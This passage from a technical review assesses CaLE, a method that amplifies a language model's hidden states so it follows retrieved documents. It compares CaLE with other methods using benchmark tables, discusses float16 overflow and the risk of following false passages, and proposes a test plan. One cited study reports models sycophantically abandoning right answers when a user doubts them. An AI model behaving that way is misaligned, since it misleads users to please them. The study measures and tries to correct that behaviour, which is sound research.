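Entries as large as 15,000 are common. An activation is usually called massive if its absolute value is over 100 and over 1,000 times the median for the same token. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 open models on 5,000 texts and found massive activations in 20 of them. For some of these models, the table gives the largest entry listed in the paper and the amplification factor that would bring it to the float16 limit.

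| Model | Largest entry | Factor that reaches 65,504 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-8B would tolerate a factor of 3 but not 5. Gemma 3 is out of range even without an edit, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) mentions reports of infinities when people ran it in float16. Model size is a poor guide across families. The two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters differ by a factor of 23, and the one with the lower value is a mixture of experts.

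These limits need a safety margin. Most of the entries come from one representative layer per model, and the peak elsewhere can be higher. For example, Qwen2.5-32B reaches 22,144 at that layer and 30,848 overall. The peaks also varied by about 10% when Chen and colleagues repeated some measurements on smaller samples of text, so a factor of 4.5 is not clearly safe for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of layer also matters. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the large values appear in early or middle layers and persist through much of the stack, so an edit at a typical CaLE layer would multiply them. In Gemma, they build up gradually and often peak late.

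Float16 can overflow in attention too. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) found attention scores above 65,504, the float16 maximum, in a Qwen model. Amplification adds little to that risk in a pre-norm model, because queries and keys are computed from normalised states.

The simplest way to avoid overflow is to run the model in bfloat16. On older graphics cards that support only float16, the weight version keeps the stream at its original size, though it can't help a model like Gemma 3 that overflows even without the edit. Another option is to skip the edit at the first token, where massive activations usually occur and the edit has little effect. This may not be enough, since *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5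 and Gemma 3. Before using float16, it helps to record the largest entry at the chosen layer over a few hundred real prompts and multiply it by α to check for overflow.

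## Gains measured against unedited models and other methods

Yuan and colleagues tested CaLE on five open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for layers chosen with the 500 labelled questions. The models decoded greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so a repeated run should give the same answers.

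They compared CaLE with early exit at its best layer and with IRCAN, the neuron-scaling method, both of which also use labels.

### CounterFact

The table gives exact match on CounterFact, for all questions and for those each model can ("known") or cannot ("unknown") answer without the context.

| Model | Questions | Unedited | Early exit | IRCAN | CaLE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | All | 54.32 | 70.76 | 71.15 | 74.98 |
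| | Unknown | 42.53 | 66.47 | 63.56 | 69.62 |
| | Known | 90.90 | 86.86 | 89.35 | 91.30 |
| Llama3.1-8B | All | 57.72 | 67.52 | 65.57 | 73.91 |
| | Unknown | 45.98 | 59.97 | 56.32 | 67.22 |
| | Known | 90.05 | 86.41 | 90.50 | 92.00 |
| Llama3.2-3B | All | 57.67 | 71.91 | 76.61 | 79.21 |
| | Unknown | 48.28 | 66.07 | 71.71 | 74.31 |
| | Known | 91.95 | 91.25 | 93.75 | 95.90 |

CaLE-A has the highest score in every row and raises the overall score by 16 to 22 points. CaLE-R comes close, with overall scores of 74.86, 71.06 and 76.81, and scores slightly higher than CaLE-A on known facts for the first two models.

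Nearly all of the gain comes from questions about unknown facts. CaLE-A raised Llama2-7B's score by 27 points on these questions and by 0.4 on questions about known facts. Judging from the unedited scores, about three-quarters of the questions were unknown to each model, which favours the method. If only a quarter had been unknown, the same improvements would have raised Llama2-7B's overall score by about 7 points instead of 21.

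Early exit alone achieves 80% of CaLE-A's gain for Llama2-7B, 61% for Llama3.1-8B and 66% for Llama3.2-3B, so much of the benefit comes from stopping the later layers from changing the answer. Early exit lost up to 4 points on known facts, but it is worth testing before CaLE because it needs no amplification factor. Yuan and colleagues report its results only on CounterFact, so its score on conflicting passages is unknown.

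The unedited scores are surprisingly low for prompts that state the answer. Llama2-7B got about 9% of known facts wrong even after receiving a true sentence that agreed with its memory, so a knowledge conflict can't explain those errors. The sentences are awkward ("Danielle Darrieux, a native French"), and exact match is strict about wording, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their form. CaLE could be correcting some of these errors as well. Counting the wrong answers that came from the model's memory would settle this, but the published scores don't separate them.

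### Ordinary and altered passages

The next table covers the other four datasets. Each cell gives the scores for the unedited model, IRCAN and CaLE-A, in that order. Scores are accuracy for StrategyQA and exact match for the others.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Average gain, CaLE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 75.84 / 75.79 / 78.19 | 76.94 / 79.08 / 80.44 | 77.32 / 78.61 / 80.69 | 78.49 / 78.74 / 79.94 | 2.7 |
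| NQ-Swap | 53.73 / 58.32 / 63.83 | 49.52 / 59.43 / 60.52 | 49.13 / 58.02 / 58.58 | 47.27 / 65.01 / 63.03 | 11.6 |
| SQuAD | 61.37 / 62.01 / 64.62 | 64.93 / 64.58 / 67.38 | 63.97 / 64.27 / 66.42 | 61.42 / 64.10 / 67.92 | 3.7 |
| StrategyQA | 80.41 / 80.41 / 83.16 | 85.86 / 87.01 / 88.11 | 87.26 / 86.76 / 89.16 | 84.86 / 84.63 / 90.41 | 3.1 |

The gains are largest on NQ-Swap, where passages contradict what the models learned in training, but the edited models still miss the passage's answer on more than a third of the questions. On NQ, which is closest to ordinary document search, CaLE-A removes 7% to 15% of errors.

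IRCAN and CaLE perform about equally well when the context conflicts with what the model has learned. On NQ-Swap, IRCAN beats CaLE-A with Gemma2-9B, by 65.01 to 63.03. CaLE-A scores higher with the other three models, but its lead is clear only with Llama2-7B and is just 1.1 and 0.6 points with the other two. IRCAN beats CaLE-R with three of the four models, and it beats CaLE-A with the same three when CaLE's layer is chosen without labels.

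CaLE has a clearer advantage on the other datasets, where IRCAN often changed the score little and sometimes lowered it. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to IRCAN, because Yuan and colleagues themselves say that methods like it apply only to fixed formats such as simple facts and multiple choice.

F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, unlike exact match. On NQ-Swap, the two scores rose by about the same amount, as expected if the edit replaced wrong names with right ones. On SQuAD, F1 rose by 2.4 points on average and exact match by 3.7, so some of the gain probably comes from answers that already overlapped with the reference and only needed a word added or removed.

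### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD), the output-level method introduced earlier, compares a run with the document and a run without it. Yuan and colleagues weighted the comparison at 0.5, so each word's final score is 1.5 times its score with the document minus 0.5 times its score without it. Suppose "Google" scores 1 with the document and −2 without it, and "Apple" scores 2.5 with it and 3.5 without it. CAD gives "Google" 1.5 · 1 − 0.5 · (−2) = 2.5 and "Apple" 1.5 · 2.5 − 0.5 · 3.5 = 2, so the answer changes from "Apple" to "Google".

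The subtraction does harm when the memorised answer is right. Suppose "French" scores 6 with or without the sentence about Danielle Darrieux, while "native", a word in that sentence, rises from 2 to 5 when the sentence is added. CAD leaves "French" at 6 but raises "native" to 6.5, so the model wrongly answers "native". The formula raises the score of any token that the document makes more likely, whether or not it answers the question.

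The table gives CounterFact scores with CAD. The numbers in brackets are the changes from the same model without CAD.

| Model | Questions | Unedited model with CAD | CaLE-A with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | All | 63.67 (+9.35) | 75.66 (+0.68) |
| | Unknown | 57.92 (+15.39) | 71.44 (+1.82) |
| | Known | 79.51 (−11.39) | 88.66 (−2.64) |
| Llama3.1-8B | All | 66.92 (+9.20) | 77.71 (+3.80) |
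| | Unknown | 60.87 (+14.89) | 73.36 (+6.14) |
| | Known | 81.61 (−8.44) | 86.21 (−5.79) |
| Llama3.2-3B | All | 69.77 (+12.10) | 82.06 (+2.85) |
| | Unknown | 64.87 (+16.59) | 78.26 (+3.95) |
| | Known | 84.36 (−7.59) | 92.05 (−3.85) |

CaLE-A on its own did better than CAD on both groups of questions, while running the model once instead of twice. Combining them gave the best overall scores. The two methods evidently correct many of the same errors, although Yuan and colleagues call them independent. For Llama2-7B, the separate gains add up to 30 points, but the combination gained 21.

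The combination, which requires a second run, beats CaLE-A alone only if enough of the questions are unknown to the model. The threshold is about half for Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B, and about 59% for Llama2-7B.

A different contrastive method hurt performance on known facts less. The version that Yuan and colleagues call contrastive decoding limits the choice to words at least a tenth as probable as the most probable word, then picks the one whose probability the context raises most. With CaLE-A on Llama3.1-8B, this method raised the score on unknown facts from 67.22 to 70.21 and left the score on known facts almost unchanged, at 92.03.

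Yuan and colleagues report none of these combinations on NQ-Swap. Nor do they report CAD alone there, although it was designed for such conflicts.

### Prompting and steering

Scores can be compared reliably only within one experiment, because even the unedited models' scores vary widely between papers. On NQ-Swap, Yuan and colleagues report 49.52% exact match for Llama3.1-8B, while Zhao and colleagues, who developed Resonant Context Anchoring, report 60.62% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.50% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained the passage's answer. This 11-point spread is as large as CaLE's gain on its own Llama3.1-8B.

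Anand and colleagues compared their steering method, ContextFocus, with plain prompting. They took the model's hidden states for a question with an instruction and a passage, subtracted those for the question alone, and averaged the difference over 1,501 NQ-Swap examples. They then added twice this vector at one layer while the model generated its answer. The prompt used for comparison attributes the passage to a man called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

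The table shows the percentage of responses on ConFiQA, a benchmark of knowledge conflicts, that contained the passage's false answer. Even the standard prompt includes an instruction to answer according to the context.

| Model | Questions | Standard prompt | Bob prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One step | 35.27 | 70.40 | 70.87 | 77.53 |
| | Several steps, one false fact | 30.20 | 36.87 | 54.47 | 48.93 |
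| | Several steps, several false facts | 12.47 | 30.00 | 53.33 | 48.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | One step | 47.27 | 64.00 | 65.93 | 74.73 |
| | Several steps, one false fact | 37.07 | 52.07 | 47.27 | 54.47 |
| | Several steps, several false facts | 28.77 | 50.60 | 40.93 | 53.40 |

On one-step questions, rewording the prompt worked about as well as steering. On questions with several steps, steering worked much better than rewording for the smaller model but worse for the larger one. Adding the reworded prompt to steering lowered the smaller model's scores on those questions.

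Yuan and colleagues did not compare CaLE with a reworded prompt. This is a serious gap because the Bob prompt did best on questions like theirs, which mostly take one step and have answers of at most a few words. Rewording a prompt also adds almost no computation and works on models whose hidden states can't be accessed.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques for controlling how models use context, including prompting, fine-tuning, contrastive decoding and suppressing memory heads. It used eleven models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, though not every technique works on every model. Its version of CounterFact differs from the CaLE version in that a third of its sentences are false. On those sentences, prompting, fine-tuning and suppressing memory heads raised scores to nearly 100% for every model that did not already have a perfect score.

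The same techniques each had a net effect close to zero on NQ and on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset with real claims and evidence, when results were averaged over helpful, conflicting and irrelevant passages. Hagström and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic datasets inflate the apparent benefit. CaLE was not among the seven techniques, but it also did better on CounterFact, where it removed 38% to 51% of the errors, than on NQ, where it removed at most 15%.

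*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) also found that several steering methods consistently improved accuracy when a passage updated the model's knowledge, but all of them reduced accuracy when the passage was a distractor.

### Context-Fidelity Boosting

Another recent alternative raises the scores of words that appear in the document. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, add a bonus to the logit of every token in the source text and leave the other logits alone. They calculate the bonus in three ways:

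- The static version adds the same constant δ every time.
- The context-aware version adds δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) · D, where D measures how much the document changes the model's next-token prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The token-aware version gives more of this bonus to words that receive more attention and are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

If δ_min is 1, δ_max is 5 and D is 0.5, the bonus is 3, which multiplies a word's odds relative to words outside the document by about 20. In the iPhone example, any bonus above 1.5 would put "Google" ahead of "Apple". Unlike amplification, the bonus doesn't require a layer that already favours "Google". But if the document mentions both companies, the static version raises both scores equally and the answer stays the same.

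Zhang and colleagues compared the method with CAD and with AdaCAD, which sets CAD's weight according to how far the predictions with and without the document differ. The passages in NQ-Synth agree with the model's memory, unlike those in NQ-Swap. The table gives accuracy for CAD, AdaCAD and the token-aware version of boosting, in that order.

| Model | NQ-Synth | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.20 / 48.30 / 60.10 | 50.06 / 73.79 / 35.73 |
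| Llama2-13B | 47.90 / 39.70 / 64.00 | 44.91 / 74.21 / 11.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.80 / 48.40 / 73.40 | 58.49 / 86.50 / 32.43 |

Boosting worked best when the passage agreed with the model's memory and worst when the two conflicted. Zhang and colleagues infer that, in a conflict, a method should suppress memory, as AdaCAD does, as well as promote the passage. CaLE does some of both, because it keeps what the chosen layer already holds and weakens what later layers add, which may include the memorised answer.

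Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the unmodified models, which is a major limitation because the table can't show that any of the methods improved on them. Their scores for COIECD, a variant of CAD that treats conflicting tokens differently, are also suspiciously low, at 1.5% to 6.3% on NQ-Swap. On CounterFact, Yuan and colleagues found COIECD about as good as CAD. A fault in the implementation or the scoring seems a more likely explanation for the low scores than COIECD making models ignore nearly every passage.

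Unlike CaLE, boosting has some evidence on longer text. Three annotators rated outputs for 100 news articles and 100 NQ-Swap questions from 1 to 5. The token-aware version averaged 4.31 for faithfulness, against 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for CAD, with similar fluency. This rating is hard to reconcile with the method's low accuracy on NQ-Swap, unless it had a large advantage on the news summaries.

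Static boosting needs no second run, and the published algorithm for the other two versions makes only one extra comparison per question, whereas CAD repeats its comparison for every token. Zhang and colleagues estimate CAD's overhead at 49 million operations per step, against 3.4 trillion for the model itself, but the 49 million evidently leaves out the second run. Timings by Anand and colleagues better show how much contrastive decoding slows generation. COIECD, which made three passes in their test, took 5.00 seconds per answer with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.91 for ordinary decoding.

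### Sampling error

Yuan and colleagues give no error bars for their scores. Most scores differ by multiples of about 0.05 points, which suggests roughly 2,000 questions per test. With that many questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of 1.1 points.

If exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.7 points. If that share is 20%, the standard error is 1.0 points. The gains of 9 to 16 points on NQ-Swap and 16 to 22 on CounterFact are therefore far too large to be chance. Most of the gains of 2 to 4 points on NQ, SQuAD and StrategyQA are probably real too, though Gemma2-9B's gain of 1.45 points on NQ is borderline. On NQ-Swap, CaLE-A's lead of 0.6 points over IRCAN with Mistral-7B is very weak evidence that it is the better method, and IRCAN's lead of 2 points with Gemma2-9B is only moderately strong evidence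 for the reverse.

Error bars of this kind would reflect only the choice of test questions. A different prompt or another sample of 500 validation questions could also change the result, but Yuan and colleagues report only one set of scores for each setting.

### Replications and newer models

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of CaLE's scores, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a model newer than those of 2024. Later studies of context use make comparisons with CAD, COIECD or steering, but not CaLE. Nobody has published CaLE results for models above 9 billion parameters or for answers longer than a few words.

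The nearest evidence on newer models comes from *TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B by putting a short note about a changed fact in the prompt and asking questions about that fact. When a model's weights still held the old fact, the model gave the old answer in 4.9% to 46.3% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. So the problem CaLE addresses persists in at least some newer models.

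The highest rate, 46.3%, was for Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of CaLE's test models. Zhao and Wu's method trains steering vectors for each note and decides which one to apply to each question. Their composite score combines accuracy on questions about the note with the share of other questions that the note leaves unharmed. On CounterFact, the score rose from 0.518 to 0.948 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.923 to 0.945 for Qwen3-14B, which already followed its notes. CaLE's gains would probably also be smaller on models like Qwen3-14B, since they make fewer errors for an edit to correct.

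The reported differences imply that CAD scored 1.5 to 25 points below the plain note in this experiment, for all five models on both datasets. This is partly because the composite penalises applying a note to the wrong question, and because Zhao and Wu tuned CAD's strength only on Qwen3-8B. Still, CAD improved every Llama model on CaLE's version of CounterFact but lowered scores on this broader test, and CaLE has not yet been tested as broadly.

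How much a newer model can improve also depends on the test. Qwen3-8B followed Zhao and Wu's notes on 88% of reworded questions, but it gave the passage's answer and no other in 36.7% of Lou and colleagues' test cases. A fair trial of CaLE on such a model would compare it with the standard prompt, a reworded prompt, early exit and CAD on the same questions, including a natural share of facts the model already knows.

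## Ways the edit does harm and tests that reveal them

A well-chosen layer and factor prevent failures such as numerical overflow and damage from shallow edits or excessive factors, but the edit can still make a model repeat a document's errors, strengthen a wrong intermediate answer or weaken computations that longer tasks need. Published tests of hidden-state amplification directly show only the first of these harms, and they count repeating the document's errors as a success. The evidence for the other two comes from related edits.

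### False passages

In the Google and Apple example, the unedited model gives the true answer and the edit replaces it with a false one. This counts as an improvement on NQ-Swap, because the reference answers are the false names in the passages. CaLE-A gains 9 to 16 points on NQ-Swap when its layers are chosen using labels. In a real system with a faulty document collection, the same gains would mean 9 to 16 more false answers per hundred questions.

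The benchmark still measures something useful, because a document can also correct an outdated memory, as in the India and China example.

Unedited models already adopt false answers easily. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question has a correct passage, a false one and an out-of-scope one, which states a true fact about a different time, place or entity. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the out-of-scope passage might give the 2016 wage, and the false passage would then present that figure as the 2015 wage. The table shows how often models switched to the misleading answer on questions they had answered correctly without a passage.

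| Passages in the prompt | False passage | Out-of-scope passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 75.4% | 29.3% |
| With the correct passage, average of both orders | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| Correct passage first | 3.9% | – |
| Misleading passage first | 38.1% | – |

When the prompt contains only a false passage, at most a quarter of the right answers survive, so an edit can destroy few of them. If the search also returns a correct passage, up to 79% survive, and an edit can destroy more. The safer order put the correct passage right after the question, before the false one, which supports the earlier advice to put the highest-ranked passage next to the question.

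*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) comes closest to measuring the harm that a context-strengthening edit adds. It tested three models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters on false statements in vague, low-confidence wording, which usually failed to override the true answer. With a steering vector applied at the most effective layers, the models copied the false answer in 34%, 46% and 15% of cases on PopQA, a set of factual questions. This edit adds a vector instead of multiplying the hidden state, but the results still show that strengthening the context can make a model answer falsely where it would otherwise have answered correctly.

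The risk also depends on how well the model learned the fact in training. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), models quickly stopped following altered passages about facts they had learned well as the alterations became more extreme. For facts they had learned weakly or not at all, their answers matched the passage more than 70% of the time, even with the most extreme alterations.

Larger and newer models also follow misleading text. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, each in four versions that differ only in the added text. The table shows the models' accuracy.

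| Model | Nothing added | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 86.1 |

If the model's agreement with the passages rises while its factual accuracy falls, amplification is making it follow false passages. No amplification factor fixes this. The remedies are better documents, checks on their sources, or training. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on equal numbers of examples with misleading, correct, irrelevant and no hints. Before training, misleading hints turned 35.0% of the model's right answers wrong. Training cut this to 16.3% and did not worsen performance in the other three conditions. Training Llama-3.2-3B only on examples with misleading hints made it much worse at using correct ones.

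### Irrelevant and missing passages

If the passage doesn't contain the answer, or the prompt has no passage, the model has to recall the answer from memory. An edit at layer l then weakens any later layer that helps with recall. If an irrelevant passage mentions a plausible name, the state at layer l may favour that name, and the edit strengthens that preference. These harms are inferences, because Yuan and colleagues report no scores for irrelevant passages or for edited models without a passage. Some steering methods described in earlier sections did lose accuracy on distracting passages.

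Irrelevant text barely affected the three unedited models in the table above. If an edited model takes names from irrelevant passages and its unedited version did not, the edit is probably the cause.

Out-of-scope passages are harder to recognise. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether such passages applied to the question, the models correctly rejected only 62.4% of them. When the prompt included a passage that a model had correctly rejected, the model still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time.

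Telling models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved the misleading answers they drew from out-of-scope passages. But this was mainly because they abstained far more often, and their accuracy fell even when they had the correct passage. Tests that combine such an instruction with amplification should count abstentions separately.

Fine-tuning a model to use context can also make it worse when the context is wrong or missing. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models on questions accompanied by eight documents. When more of these documents were relevant, the models later did better with supporting documents but worse with conflicting documents or none. Training only the attention sublayers made the models more vulnerable to conflicting documents, while training only the MLPs preserved more of their accuracy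 without documents. Amplification doesn't change what a model has learned, but it also weakens the late MLPs, so it is worth testing the amplified model without documents.

### Amplifying only some questions

A system can avoid some of this damage by leaving the edit off for certain questions. The rule that takes the least compute is to apply the edit only when the search returns a passage with a high enough relevance score. This leaves the edit off for questions without documents and many with irrelevant ones, but a false passage can still be relevant enough to turn it on.

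A second condition is whether the model has already learned the answer. On CounterFact, nearly all of CaLE's gain came from facts the models hadn't learned, so restricting the edit to such facts would keep most of the gain. A false passage also has no right answer to displace when the model never learned one. But the restriction would also preserve outdated answers, such as China having the largest population. Checking what the model has learned takes an extra run without the passage or a reliable estimate of the model's confidence.

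A third option is to predict errors. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found that steering corrected some faulty reasoning but spoiled some answers that had been right. It therefore trained a classifier on the model's early activations and steered only when the classifier predicted a wrong answer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A classifier of this quality might trigger the edit on 75% of errors and 25% of right answers. If repairs were spread evenly over the errors and damage evenly over the right answers, the system would keep three quarters of the repairs and a quarter of the damage.

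Error prediction can backfire when the passage is false. If the model is about to repeat the falsehood, a good classifier predicts an error and switches on the edit, which makes the false answer more likely.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that steers the model only when a probe's conflict score exceeds a threshold, so the probe has to run at every step. Such a probe could detect that the passage and the model's memory disagree, but not which one is right. To determine that, a system would also need outside evidence, such as the document's date, its source or whether other passages agree with it.

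*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) separates cases where a retrieval-augmented model should refuse from cases of conflict. Steering vectors for the two gave partial control in a test of only 80 examples. A signal that the model should refuse would be a good reason to leave amplification off, because the passage probably contains no answer to amplify.

For any of these conditions to work in a single run, the system must decide before layer l, for example with a probe on a lower layer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) addresses a related problem: it tries to predict, before the model writes its full answer, whether a steering edit will succeed. *GAPS* (2026) makes a separate decision for each neuron at each step. Amplifying this way would multiply only some entries of the hidden state, which would change its direction, and the 1/α rule would no longer hold. Yuan and colleagues used the same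 factor for every question in a dataset, so their results don't show how much any of these conditions would help CaLE.

### Wrong intermediate answers

Amplification increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead at the chosen layer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a passage names a company's founder and its current chief executive, and the question asks for the founder. At layer l, the chief executive scores 2.0 and the founder 1.8, and the later layers add 0.5 to the founder. The unedited model answers correctly, by 2.3 to 2.0. With α = 3, the scores at layer l triple, and if the later layers still add only 0.5 to the founder, the chief executive wins by 6.0 to 5.9.

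Overall scores can hide this kind of damage. On CounterFact facts that Llama2-7B already knew, CaLE-A raised the score by only 0.4 points. The edit may have corrected 0.4% of the answers and damaged none, or corrected 5.4% and damaged 5%. The gain shows only that the edit corrected more answers than it damaged when the passages were true.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested an edit on two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models had to name the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. The edit increased attention from the text to the object's part of the image, in every layer and head. The table shows the share of originally right answers that became wrong.

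| Attention to the object, before rescaling | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 3.26% |
| 7.4 times | 4.74% |
| 20 times | 9.99% |

Veikherman and colleagues chose the middle setting because it was the strongest one that kept damage below 5%. It corrected 25.2% of the errors where a probe had found the necessary evidence in the hidden states, and 12% of those where it had not. This difference supports diagnosing errors before editing, although three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained.

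These rates also suggest when such an edit stops being worthwhile. If they apply to the same set of questions, and e is the share the model gets wrong, the edit gains more than it loses when

25.2 · e > 4.74 · (1 − e),

or when e is above 16%. A model that is right more than 84% of the time would lose more answers than it gained, even if every error had detectable evidence. The exact threshold won't carry over to amplification, which doesn't change attention directly. But the more accurate a model already is, the less damage an edit can afford to do.

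A typical sign of a wrong intermediate answer is a name or date that appears in the right passage but answers a different question. The logit lens can show whether it already ranked above the correct answer at layer l. It may help to use a smaller factor, edit a different layer, or remove distracting sentences from the prompt.

### Reasoning, formatting and long answers

The edit should most impair computations that take several steps after layer l, but short answers may hide the loss. CaLE-A's gains on StrategyQA show that it doesn't generally prevent reasoning, though that test puts the evidence in the prompt and needs only a true-or-false answer. Long written reasoning and strict output formats are untested.

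The edit is more likely to cause an error in a longer answer. Suppose it adds a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each token, independently of the other tokens, and the model never recovers from one. A five-token name then has about a 0.5% chance of failure, while a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance. Each mistake also becomes part of the model's input for later tokens, which can start a loop of repeated phrases.

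Adding vectors inside a model can cause this kind of breakdown. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from abandoning a right answer when a user doubts it. Single-layer edits to the residual stream or the MLPs often made the output worse, and stronger edits didn't consistently have larger effects. Edits to several MLP layers frequently produced incoherent or repetitive text, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B at a fixed strength.

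| MLP layers edited | First answer | Answer after the user's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| 1 | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 41.5% | 36.0% |

Editing one layer helped, but editing four lowered the score on the first answer by ten points. Steering selected attention heads was more stable and reduced the share of right answers that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. All these results show that an edit can do well on one measure while damaging the text, but because the edits all add a vector, they don't show how often CaLE would break a long answer.

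Late layers also finish words and correct intermediate predictions, as in the "autoreceptor" example. Weakening them could produce broken words, missing brackets, repeated phrases or answers that never end. Using a smaller factor or amplifying only the first few answer tokens can reduce the risk. Another option is to have the edited model extract a short answer and the unedited model write the full response, without reusing the edited keys and values.

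### A test plan

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) notes that research on steering has mostly focused on constructing the edits, leaving open how to test their reliability in deployment. The following tests cover the harms above for amplification. The first four check the edit itself, and the others look for side effects.

1. **Set α to 1.** This repeats the installation check: the logits should not change.

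2. **Multiply the hidden state after the last layer, just before the final normalisation.** In a pre-norm model, this should leave the probabilities practically unchanged. A factor of 4 avoids most rounding differences. Compare the probabilities as well as the answers. If the hook is after the normalisation by mistake, it multiplies the logits, and greedy decoding still chooses the same words.

3. **Try early exit at the same layer.** If it does as well as the edit on every test, either the later layers aren't needed for this task or the tests are too easy to show what they contribute.

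4. **Use the same factor at several other layers, including an early one.** If the gain is equally large everywhere, it probably doesn't come from information specific to the chosen layer. Controls like this can be revealing. When Genadi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B's MLPs, their trained vector reduced the share of abandoned right answers from 51.7% to 44.4%, but a random vector reduced it to 44.7%.

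5. **Ask the same questions with correct, false, irrelevant and no passages.** Keeping the questions fixed, as Sun and colleagues do, means that differences between the sets come from the passages. If possible, add out-of-scope passages, and prompts with both a correct and a false passage in each order.

6. **Compare every answer with both the true answer and the passage's answer.** Lou and colleagues use four labels for conflicts: memorised answer only, passage's answer only, both, or neither. They check the first 256 generated tokens, which also catches answers that mention both. For each set, report repairs, damage and abstentions separately:

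   damage rate = right answers that become wrong / all answers that were right before the edit.

If the edit makes 5% of 300 previously correct answers wrong, that damage rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If it makes none of them wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%.

7. **Test long answers, strict formats and written reasoning.** Count loops, cut-off answers and outputs that a program can't parse. Also check the final answers, because fluent text can still reach the wrong conclusion.

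### PRISM's rule for side effects

These tests still leave the question of how much damage to accept. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, set an explicit limit. They steer models towards or away from harmful tool calls, which are requests to run an external program, such as one that rejects job applicants from poor areas. For each direction they choose the strength as follows:

1. Try strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on validation examples.
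2. Reject any strength that lowers accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks by more than five percentage points.
3. Reject any strength that raises one of four failure rates by more than five points. The four are malformed output, cut-off output, tool calls that a program can't parse, and excessive repetition or unprintable characters.
4. Among the remaining strengths, find the largest improvement, then choose the smallest strength within one standard error of it.
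5. If no remaining strength improves the result, set the strength to zero, which means no intervention.

When the aim was to reduce harmful calls, the rule chose zero, meaning no intervention, for both Qwen models. In 340 validation responses, the unedited models had made no calls that the edit could reduce. With amplification, the rule could likewise choose no intervention (α = 1) for a model that already follows its documents.

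The rule needs enough validation tasks to be reliable. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength using 86 legitimate tasks. With that many, an edit that changes whether the answer is right on 10% of tasks and truly lowers accuracy by eight points would pass the five-point limit about one time in five. With 500 tasks, it would pass about one time in seventy. Even so, the edits they chose stayed within the limit on 914 separate tasks, where accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points.

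### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's search system returns a correct passage for 850 of 1,000 questions and a false one for the other 150. The table shows the number of true answers.

| Passage | Questions | Unedited | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 850 | 765 (90%) | 782 (92%) | +17 |
| False | 150 | 60 (40%) | 36 (24%) | −24 |
| All | 1,000 | 825 | 818 | −7 |

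The edit helps when the passage is correct but makes the system less accurate overall. If all 24 lost answers changed to the false passage's answer, a faithfulness benchmark would count them as gains, for a total of 41 more successes.

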